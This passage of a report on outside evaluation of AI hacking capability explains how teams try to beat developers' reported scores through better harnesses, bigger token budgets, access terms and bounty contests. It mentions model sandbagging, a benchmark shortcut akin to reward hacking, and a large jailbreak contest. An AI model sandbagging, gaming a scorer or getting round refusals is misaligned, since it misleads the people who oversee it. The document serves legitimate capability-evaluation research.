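| Time | Four people for 20 business days: 15 for tuning, 5 for final runs and reading transcripts |
| Computing cost | $10,000 for tuning and up to $9,600 for the final runs |
| Beating the score | B solves at least 12 more tasks than A (15 points) |
| Reaching the alarm level | C solves at least 40 of the 80 tasks |
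| Publication | The team publishes whatever it finds. The developer has 10 business days to point out errors and dangerous details, but no veto |

The 15-point margin allows for luck. If A scores 30% and B scores 45%, and we treat the two sets of 80 runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/80 + 0.45 × 0.55/80), or about 7.6 points. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation when the gap is about twice that size. The team could detect a smaller gap by running every task several times under both setups and comparing the results task by task, since some tasks are hard for any harness. Five runs per task under each setup would raise the cost of A and B from $1,600 to $8,000.

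The team can also use setup A to check that it has the right model and a working copy of the developer's test. If A's score is far from 30%, the team should find out why before interpreting B or C.

The alarm level is separate from the margin. B might beat A by 20 points and still score below 50%, in which case the developer under-elicited its model but may have reached the right conclusion. C might reach 50% even though B does no better than A, which would mean that the developer's harness was fine but its budget was too small for this attacker. A result just short of the alarm level, such as 38 of 80, would be weak evidence either way, because the standard error of a score near 50% on 80 tasks is almost six points.

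The team gets only one set of final runs. If it could rerun the held-out tasks with several harnesses and report the best score, that score would partly reflect luck. This problem grows when many teams compete for a prize.

### How much access the outsiders need

An outside team can find only the kinds of under-elicitation that its access to the model lets it test for. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and see the outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see limited information about the model's inner workings and fine-tune it on their own data. With white-box access, they can see and change the model's internal activity and control how fine-tuning works.

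Anyone can use a released model through its public interface, which is enough to raise the budget or try better prompts and tools, as other researchers did with Meta's hacking tests. But outsiders have to wait until the model is on sale, usage limits may stop them from running enough tries, and they may mistake a refusal for inability. The developer can solve the last problem by providing a helpful-only version and switching off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access, along with permission to read the model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate thinking. The traces can show whether the model tried and failed or held back on purpose, if it writes its reasons down.

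Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no prompt does, so it belongs in tests of open-weight models such as gpt-oss and of closed models that users can fine-tune. Another form of grey-box access is log-probabilities, from which a team can calculate how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives the right answer to a short question 2% of the time, a team that samples 50 answers has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing it, but the log-probabilities can show the 2% directly. They are less useful for a hacking task with thousands of steps, which has no single answer whose probability the team could look up.

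Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, because a model's internal activity can reveal abilities and sandbagging that its answers don't. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models. They reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

| Access | Under-elicitation it can expose | What it can still miss |
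|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Weak harness, poor prompts, too few tries | Ability hidden by refusals or filters |
| Helpful-only model, filters off | Ability hidden by refusals or filters | Ability that none of the team's prompts bring out |
| Reasoning traces | Misread instructions, sandbagging that the model writes about | Sandbagging that the model doesn't write about |
| Fine-tuning | Ability that some further training brings out | Ability that needs more data or computing than the team has |
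| Log-probabilities | Rare right answers to short questions | Ability on long tasks |
| Weights or full internal access | Knowledge and sandbagging visible in internal activity | Ability that needs a harness or training method nobody has tried |

These forms of access don't replace one another. A team with a model's weights could still get a low score on a long hacking task if its harness is poor, and even an excellent harness can't get a team past a filter that the developer won't switch off.

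Outsiders also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues combine all three into access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and reasoning traces | Minimal, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions) and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Substantial, including detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
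| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Outside teams get full transcripts only at AL3, but transcripts would be valuable at any level. A team that has sorted the developer's failed runs knows which tool crashed and where the model gave up, and can start tuning there. A team with little time, though, can't use much information.

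The time given to outside evaluators has fallen furthest short of these levels. They had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, much less than even AL1 calls for. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own harness or rerun failed tests. A week is therefore enough to run existing tests but rarely enough for a serious attempt to beat a score. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline because they give precise results from fewer runs.

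Developers have reasons to limit access. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an attack, and someone with log-probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting how long accounts last and logging what evaluators do. They call AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They relied on public information, so some companies may already give outsiders more access than the paper reports.

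### Help from the developer

The people who know best how to get good performance from a model usually work for its developer. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the most out of its models. It also asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding-agent software, rather than test only the bare model. It shares reasoning traces when evaluators need them to check for deception or sandbagging, and METR and Apollo Research have had this access since GPT-5.

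This kind of advice can make a large difference. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important information from a long run as it grows. An outside team that didn't know this might spend weeks on a harness without compaction, get a lower score than OpenAI's and wrongly conclude that OpenAI had done enough to bring out the model's abilities.

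The drawback is that the outsiders start from the developer's ideas. If OpenAI's engineers have overlooked a better way to organise a long attack, a team that begins with Codex and follows their advice may overlook it too. A developer could also steer evaluators away from a promising technique, deliberately or not, and the evaluators would have trouble noticing.

The drawback matters mainly when the attempt fails. If the team gets a higher score, the model has the ability no matter who suggested the method. A failure is weaker evidence that no better method exists, because the two efforts were not independent. Refusing help doesn't solve this, since a failure by a team that knew too little about the model is also weak evidence.

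With enough time, a team can work first without the developer's advice and then with it. In the example protocol, it could spend the first five days working without advice and save that version of the harness. It could then read the developer's guidance and spend the other ten tuning days improving the harness. Running both versions on the held-out tasks would show how much the advice helped, and would add at most $800 in computing costs at the developer's budget. Codex is open source, so the team can also read and change it. A minimum baseline does no harm as long as the evaluators also try to improve on it.

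OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing models from different companies, but OpenAI presumably develops Codex and its own models with each other in mind. If a rival's model scores lower in Codex, the harness may be part of the reason. This is less of a problem when outsiders try to beat OpenAI's own score.

### Payment, confidentiality and publication

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or in model credits, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to find nothing, but an evaluator who wants another contract or early access to the next model still has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

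In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the groups that test its models before release. One excerpt lets evaluators use their work for noncommercial research and academic publication if they don't disclose confidential information, but they must submit it for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing prior to any publication". OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing. It has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, so the clause has not generally kept outside findings secret. But the public might not hear about a report that OpenAI had blocked, because the contract terms are confidential.

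The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of non-public models, including versions and snapshots that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Companies don't normally release helpful-only versions, so results from one would stay confidential after the ordinary version went on sale, unless OpenAI gave permission. Another excerpt exempts results from non-commercial research on the publicly available version, and ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. An evaluator who accepts deeper access may therefore have less freedom to publish than someone who buys an account.

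The EU Code sets a higher standard for independence. It defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. A group that accepts an occasional fee could probably qualify, but one that earned most of its income from a single developer probably could not. The European Commission doesn't say how much income would amount to dependence.

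The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests run before release without express permission. This protects held-out tasks, which a developer could otherwise read from its logs and use in training. For tests after release, developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Nor may they block publication for more than 30 business days, other than in exceptional cases such as when publishing would make the danger materially worse.

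The 30-day limit doesn't clearly apply to tests before release, the kind that OpenAI's excerpts cover. For those tests, the developer must send any available outside reports to the EU's AI Office while respecting confidentiality agreements and letting the evaluators keep control over publication. A contract that requires the developer's approval to publish is hard to reconcile with that control, although a developer could argue that the confidentiality exception allows it.

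### What the rules require

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for each major risk, including help with weapons and large-scale hacking. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, so a shorter period isn't automatically a violation.

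Developers can skip outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher than the older one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the newer model to cause harm and know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The developer runs the benchmarks itself and must follow the Code's elicitation standards and leave a safety margin. If it still under-elicits the newer model, the low scores could help exempt that model from the outside test that might have exposed the mistake.

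A developer is also excused if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its report to the AI Office why no outside evaluator took part.

None of these provisions calls for an attempt to exceed the developer's score. The outside evaluators have to meet the Code's general standard for elicitation, which requires state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation. This should push them towards strong harnesses and large budgets, but they could meet the standard with entirely different tasks, whose results nobody could compare with the developer's. After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces,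 and the version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators could try to beat the published score, but only once the model is on the market, and the developer need not give this access for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it contained broad requirements for outside assessment and no announced means of enforcement. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027. They have set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

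Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described the auditors' job as assessing whether the companies' controls work. She criticised the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but Duball's description of the requirements as broad fits her complaint. Neither account mentions an attempt to beat a reported score. An auditor could confirm that a company tests every model for hacking ability, follows its written procedure and reports the results to its board, without anyone checking whether a better harness would double the score.

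## Making the attempt and finding where a higher score comes from

Once both sides have agreed on terms, the outside team starts from the developer's setup and changes one thing at a time, so that it can say where any gain came from:

1. Run the developer's test as described and check that the published score comes out.
2. Give the model more tries at each task and leave everything else alone.
3. Improve the harness, for example with better tools, longer runs or a better memory.
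4. Improve the prompt.
5. Train the model further, if the terms allow it.

This order runs roughly from least to most effort. Extra tries need no new code, while a good harness can take weeks to build. Training comes last because the team would have to repeat its earlier measurements on the new model, and because a poor harness could hide any improvement from training. A fair comparison tests the trained and untrained models in the same final harness, with the same number of tries.

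A gain on the tuning tasks may shrink or grow on the held-out ones. *Self-Harness* (2026), which tests a way of improving harnesses automatically, reports results on the two sets separately. On a set of software bugs, the model GLM-5 gained 4.5 points on the tuning tasks but only 1.5 on the held-out ones, as one would expect if some of the improvements helped only on the tuning tasks. On a set of command-line tasks, MiniMax M2.5 gained 7 points on the tuning tasks and 21 on the held-out ones. Judging from the percentages, this held-out set seems to have had only 21 tasks, tried twice each. Scores on so few tasks are noisy, so luck probably played a large part.

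### Getting the published score first

Skipping the replication can produce a large but meaningless gain. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a quiz of 2,189 multiple-choice questions, and got 0.3%. The test allowed five tokens per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejected any request with a limit below 16. Every question returned an error message, and the scoring program picked out stray letters from A to D in the error text and graded them as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A team that had skipped the replication and used its own harness would have beaten the first score by about 81 points and might have credited its tools.

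Replication is harder when the developer hasn't said how it ran the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. Mavrin (2026) pointed out in *In harmony with gpt-oss* that OpenAI disclosed very little about the tools and harness it used. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 62.4% in the model card but 26% on the test's public leaderboard. *ReCUBE* (2026), a study of how models write code for large projects, left gpt-oss-20b out of its main agent results because the model made about 25 formatting errors per task in a standard harness.

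Mavrin found the first clue in the logs of the leaderboard runs, where the model had called a tool named apply_patch 860 times although the harness didn't offer it. OpenAI's Codex software has a tool of that name for editing files, and Mavrin concluded that the model had learned to use it in training rather than hallucinated it. To find other tools like it, Mavrin ran gpt-oss-20b without defining any tools and recorded which ones it tried to call. When asked for a list of tools, the model named more than 170, most of them invented, so Mavrin kept only those it had both listed and tried to call.

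The message format was the other obstacle. OpenAI had trained the model on a format called Harmony, which most software converts to a more common one, sometimes distorting the model's output. Mavrin wrote a harness that used Harmony throughout and moved the tool definitions to the system message, where the model used them more reliably than in the place OpenAI's documentation suggested. The scores then matched:

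| Test | OpenAI's score (%) | Mavrin's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) with tools, medium reasoning | 90.4 | 91.7 |

The 95% confidence interval for Mavrin's first score runs from 56.2% to 64.8%, so a small difference from OpenAI's result could have gone unnoticed. Mavrin also retried the high-reasoning runs that had overflowed the model's context until they produced a final answer, which may have raised that score slightly.

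Mavrin's replication succeeded by matching OpenAI's score, which is good evidence that OpenAI's model could really get the published scores and that mismatched harnesses had caused the low ones. It doesn't show whether gpt-oss-20b could score above 60.7%, which an outside attempt has to find out. Replication still matters to such an attempt, because a bad baseline makes later improvements look bigger than they are. A team that raised the larger model's score from 26% to 50% could claim to have nearly doubled it, even though the new score was still 12 points below OpenAI's.

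A list of tools in the model card would have saved Mavrin most of this work. An outside team that can negotiate with the developer should ask for the original harness.

### Project Naptime, one change at a time

The Meta hacking test whose score rose from 5% to 100% was part of CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test suite on which models from other companies also did badly. Two of its tests gave the model the source code of a small program. In the buffer overflow test, the model had to find an input that made the program print a score it should never print. In the advanced memory corruption test, the input had to crash the program. The model had to answer in a fixed format, with no room to reason and no way to run the program.

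Glazunov and Brand (2024) worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, and thought these conditions were unrealistically difficult. In June 2024 they published the reruns that raised the score, using Project Naptime, their own harness for this kind of work. The models they tested are long out of date, but few published attempts separate the causes of a higher score as clearly.

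Glazunov and Brand began by running Meta's prompt unchanged. On buffer overflow, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1, close to the 0.05 that Meta had reported. With twenty tries per task it scored 0.20. But the test gave half credit for any input whose length fell within a certain four-byte range, and every success in these runs came from that half credit, so the extra tries had mostly rewarded lucky guesses. The GPT models varied their answers more than Google's Gemini models, so they hit the range more often. The researchers expected scores from this method to level off at about 0.50, however many tries they allowed.

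Next, the Naptime harness gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and a tool for submitting answers, which the system checked automatically. The model could take up to 16 steps per try. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose to 0.71 with one try and 1.00 with ten. Extra calls to the model don't explain the gain on their own. One Naptime try can involve 16 calls, so comparing it with one quick answer is a little unfair, but even twenty quick answers had reached only 0.20.

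The last change was to the prompt. Meta's prompt didn't mention that the task involved a security flaw, and Glazunov and Brand had at first left this out too. When they read the transcripts, they saw that the omission was holding the smaller models back. They added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get a score of 1.0. With twenty tries, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Without that sentence, they could easily have concluded that the smaller model lacked the skill, when much of the trouble was the missing instruction.

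On advanced memory corruption, they changed the scorer first. They added AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it makes an illegal memory access, to detect crashes more consistently. This doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score with a single try and the original prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. The model was no better at the task, so a team in this position should measure later gains from 0.32.

Naptime eventually reached 0.76 on this test, and the announcement compared that with a previous best of 0.24. The 0.24 must have belonged to another model, because GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 0.16. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the programs had an unintended easy solution. A helper function stopped the program whenever it met a character other than a letter or digit, so a model could cause a "crash" without finding the intended flaw, much like reward hacking. After they removed the check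 and ran everything again, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.76 to 0.55, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which made it the best of the four models.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores show how the harness and the extra tries worked together:

| Test | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
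| Memory corruption, with AddressSanitizer | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, with AddressSanitizer and no shortcut | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The gain attributed to the harness depends on the order of the steps. On buffer overflow, the harness adds 0.69 if the team introduces it before the extra tries and 0.80 if it comes after them. In the bottom row, the harness and the extra tries each add 0.06 alone but 0.29 together. A team that tested each change separately and dropped those with small effects would have dropped both.

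With two changes, the remedy is to run all four combinations, as Glazunov and Brand did. Five changes would produce 32 combinations, which is usually too many to run. A practical compromise is to add changes one at a time, keep the ones that seem to help, and then remove each in turn from the finished setup.

### InterCode-CTF: a higher score from different models

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI hacking, ran that kind of removal test in another well-known 2024 attempt, using InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles written for high-school students. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, called the flag, that the solver must find. Google DeepMind had used the set to test Gemini 1.0. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that the strongest versions could solve various entry-level challenges but struggled when they had to explore and plan further ahead. *Countering Autonomous Cyber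 Threats* (2024) describes Gemini's result on InterCode-CTF as only slightly better than an open-source model's.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade (2024) reported that DeepMind had solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%) and that they had solved 81 of 85 (95%). They concluded that earlier studies had not reached the full extent of models' capabilities. But DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, while Palisade used OpenAI's GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan. The task sets also differed slightly, because Palisade dropped 15 tasks that needed the internet, vision or information that no longer existed, and said that DeepMind had dropped the same 15 and seven more. That would leave DeepMind with 78 tasks rather than 81.

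Palisade didn't run Gemini in the better harness, so the jump from 29% to 95% doesn't show that DeepMind under-elicited Gemini 1.0. Palisade's runs with the models it did test are better evidence of what a harness can do. In the original harness, a model could take ten steps, see only its last five actions and read only the first 500 characters of each result. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one try and 43 with ten. In the final harness, GPT-4o did all the work itself, including the planning, and solved 79 with five tries. Each try allowed 30 steps, so the model had up to 150 steps per task instead of 100, a modest increase compared with the near doubling in solved tasks.

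Most of the improvements were simple. Palisade let the model see its whole history, allowed longer outputs, had it write down its reasoning before each action, and asked it to make a plan partway through. Like Mavrin, the team also looked for clues in the model's failed actions and installed the software packages it had tried to use.

Turtayev and colleagues then removed or weakened one component at a time:

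| Change to the final harness | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Weaker model (GPT-4o mini) for reasoning and actions | 71 |
| No enforced format for commands and answers | 73 |
| 10 steps per try instead of 30 | 77 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Planning by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |

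Apart from the model, only the enforced format made a difference of more than four tasks. Differences of two or three tasks could easily be luck. The small losses don't add up to the 36-task gain over the original harness, probably because one component can partly make up for the lack of another. For example, a model without a plan can still recover if it has 30 steps, and a model with ten steps can still succeed if the right software is already installed.

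Palisade had some doubts about its score because an agent based on an older model sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles, which suggested that some answers were in its training data. When the team asked an agent to guess flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns, perhaps because those puzzles were easy. Even if all nine came from memory, the score would still be 72 of 85 tasks, or 85%. Turtayev and colleagues added that leaked answers might help explain why OpenAI's models started from a higher baseline than Gemini, which is another reason not to compare the 95% with the 29%.

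### Bigger budgets on newer models

Harness and budget still make a large difference with recent models. Compaction, which helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's simulated networks, replaces the older part of a long record with a summary so the model can keep working when its context fills up. Without it, the harness must either stop the run or throw away early discoveries such as a stolen password.

*CyberFactory* (2026) measured the effect of compaction while keeping the harness and time limit the same. On hacking tasks that took more than 40 tool calls, compaction raised the success rate by 8.5 points and cut failures from running out of context by 11.7 points. Another comparison in the paper changed two things at once, giving GLM 5.2 a written guide to analysing vulnerabilities and replacing one 60-minute try with five separate 15-minute tries. The success rate per try was higher with the guide,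 even though each try had a quarter of the time, so the guide almost certainly helped. The comparison doesn't measure how much the guide would help at equal time.

Compaction doesn't always affect scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) varied the point at which compaction started on three long benchmarks in research and software. For two models with million-token context windows, the starting point made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse on one benchmark when compaction started earlier, and perhaps on another. The study attributes the small effects partly to the tasks, which have a fixed goal and leave the agent's work on disk, where the agent can find it again. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An outside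 team running hacking tests should check that its summaries keep rules such as staying inside the isolated network.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed evidence on token budgets. A tenfold increase in budget brought gains of up to 59% on a set of simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A team that stopped each attempt at 10 million could have failed every time, however many attempts it made.

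The same thing happens on shorter tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI also estimated the longest hacking task that the best recent models could complete 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens, it was a task that would take a human about two hours, and with 50 million, about 14 hours.

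### Reading a curve that has not flattened

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends plotting success against budget by imposing lower budgets on finished runs, which avoids separate runs at every level. If a run found the flag after 18 million tokens, it counts as a success at 20 million and a failure at 10 million. Every point on the curve uses the same runs, so only the budget differs. The method assumes that the model works the same way whatever its limit, which may not hold if the prompt tells the model how many tokens it has left.

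The resulting curve usually climbs steeply and then bends. AISI found that on its hacking tasks, each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. Researchers therefore plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, where such a curve looks like a straight line. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how steep the line still was at the highest budget:

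remaining growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Suppose a model solves 52% of tasks by 25 million tokens and 55% by 50 million. Its score is growing by 3 ÷ 0.30, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the developer's alarm level is 60% and the line stays straight, the model would reach it at roughly 160 million tokens, about three times the tested budget. A report that gave only the 55% would make the model seem safely below that level. The straight line is a guess, and the team can check it only by buying more tokens. The team should publish the last part of the curve along with the score, and describe the score as the result for that harness and budget.

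McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's curve as nearly flat if its remaining growth was below one point. On 71 short hacking tasks, none of ten models had a nearly flat curve at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI before release, OpenAI reported that the model's performance also kept improving up to AISI's limits of 50 million tokens on short tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

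The one-point rule is sensitive to small differences. Five runs on each of 71 tasks make 355 runs, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for a curve to count as rising. On The Last Ones, a single task with five runs, one extra step in one run would be enough. The steepness of the curve is a better guide than whether it counts as rising.

The same study shows that the value of tokens depends on the task:

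| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

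AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A bigger computing budget will therefore probably help an outside team more on hacking tasks than on written questions about biology.

### When the curve looks flat

A curve can be flat because the tasks are too easy to show the limit of the model's ability. On AISI's short hacking tasks, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time, even on the longest tasks and with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI noted that its longest task would take a human 12 hours, so the test can't show where these models begin to fail. A team that gets this result needs harder tasks rather than more tokens.

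The curve may also be flat because the team is dividing its tokens badly among runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On HealthBench, where longer runs had added almost nothing, ten short runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. The 78% is a pass@10 score, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten runs solves it, so it means less to a user who can't tell which answer is right. On SWE-Bench Pro the gain was only three points and appeared only near the largest budget, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with it split. For a long attack on a simulated network, a team should make the runs long enough to finish before adding more.

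Sometimes scores stop rising with more tries because of the harness. With Meta's original prompt and AddressSanitizer, Glazunov and Brand's scores on memory corruption levelled off by about twenty tries, but under Naptime they kept rising. On the version of the test that still had the shortcut, Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.60 with twenty tries to 0.68 with forty, and to 0.76 with twenty tries of 32 steps each. Someone who saw only the results from the original setup would have estimated the model's limit at less than half the score it later reached.

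Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found the same problem in much newer models. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model has to exploit known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each task has 16 milestones, the last of which is running any code the attacker likes. The models could take up to 2,000 turns, but under the benchmark's original rule a run ended as soon as the model replied without using a tool, usually because it had declared the task finished or hopeless. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model, ended 93% of its runs this way with turns left, so a larger turn budget would have changed almost nothing.

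Kang and colleagues then had the harness ask the model to continue each time it stopped, and summarise the record whenever it grew too long. On the 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had fully solved, MiMo's score, the share of milestones it reached in at least one of three runs, rose from 32.4% to 53.3%. But additional turns soon helped much less. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 points out of 16 between turns 101 and 200, and only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, when it was trying to stop on 42% of its turns.

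The summaries turned out to be part of the problem. Many of them recorded that some milestone was impossible, and the model then started again from that summary as if the matter were settled. DeepSeek tried to stop after an average of 66 turns when its summary contained such a judgment and 116 turns when it didn't. In runs where the model had declared a milestone impossible, it reached that milestone about half as often as in runs where it hadn't. Some of this may be because models call a milestone impossible when they are already stuck. To test whether the summaries were holding the models back, Kang and colleagues made the harness start a fresh summary whenever at least four of the last 20 replies were attempts to stop. They also told the model to write that it had not yet found a way, rather than that no way existed. With the same limit of 2,000 turns, MiMo's score rose from 53.3% to 67.0%.

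That is higher than the 58.6% that GPT-5.5 scored on the same tasks, but GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns. Kang and colleagues did not run it in their own harness, so they can't say what it would score with 2,000 turns and better summaries.

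## Paying the public to do better: bounties and open competitions

Kang and colleagues raised MiMo's score with an idea about summaries that anyone with the benchmark could have tried. Any single evaluation team will miss some ideas like that. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, therefore propose that many teams compete to get the best performance out of AI on a set of tasks, for a prize they call an elicitation bounty.

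Software companies have long paid outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting security flaws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that AI developers try similar bounties for bias and safety problems, partly because more outside scrutiny would make people more likely to confirm or refute claims about AI systems. An elicitation bounty applies the same idea to a claim that a model can't do something.

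### What the organiser pays for

The organiser may be the developer, a government institute or a nonprofit. It writes the tasks or borrows them from an existing contest, and decides which models and budgets to allow. It can then pay for different things:

| Payment for | How the organiser checks an entry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score | Runs the entrant's harness on held-out tasks | The winner may only have been lucky |
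| A solved task | Checks the answer and reads the transcript | A single success doesn't show how reliable the model is |
| A harness, bought or licensed | Runs it on its own tasks and models | A harness built around one model may suit another badly |

Bounties for breaking a model's safeguards are more common than elicitation bounties, which pay for making the model good at a task. Gray Swan ran one safeguard-breaking contest, with AISI as main sponsor, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. They succeeded 62,000 times and won $171,800. Each success shows that a user can get past the model's refusals, but a model that agrees to write an exploit may still write a bad one. If the model in an elicitation bounty keeps refusing, entrants have to break its safeguards first, so their scores will reflect both skills unless the organiser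 supplies a helpful-only version.

The organiser also has to check that the model did the work. Capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests are easy to score because a program can check each flag, as in InterCode-CTF, but the flag doesn't show whether the model or a person found it. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes entering the agent BoxPwnr in a contest for AI agents that the security-training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. The agent came fifth, with 38 of 45 flags. 0ca solved no challenges by hand, but watched the agents and, when one stopped, encouraged it to try something new. This may be fair elicitation, since Kang and colleagues later had their harness do something similar automatically, but organisers should state in the rules whether it is allowed. Publishing every attempt, as 0ca did, lets others judge whether the model did the work.

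Ordinary capture-the-flag contests are becoming less useful for measuring AI capabilities because people and agents now work together, so a team's rank can't show what the model could have done alone. At Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had an agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

### Palisade's two competitions

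In March 2025 Palisade Research added tracks for AI agents to two Hack The Box competitions. In the first, AI vs. Humans, teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade chose challenges that an agent could solve without connecting to other machines, and aimed for a set hard enough that its own React&Plan agent would solve only about half. It offered $7,500 in prizes. A week later, it invited the same AI teams to Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual contest with 62 challenges.

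| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved (of 20) | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
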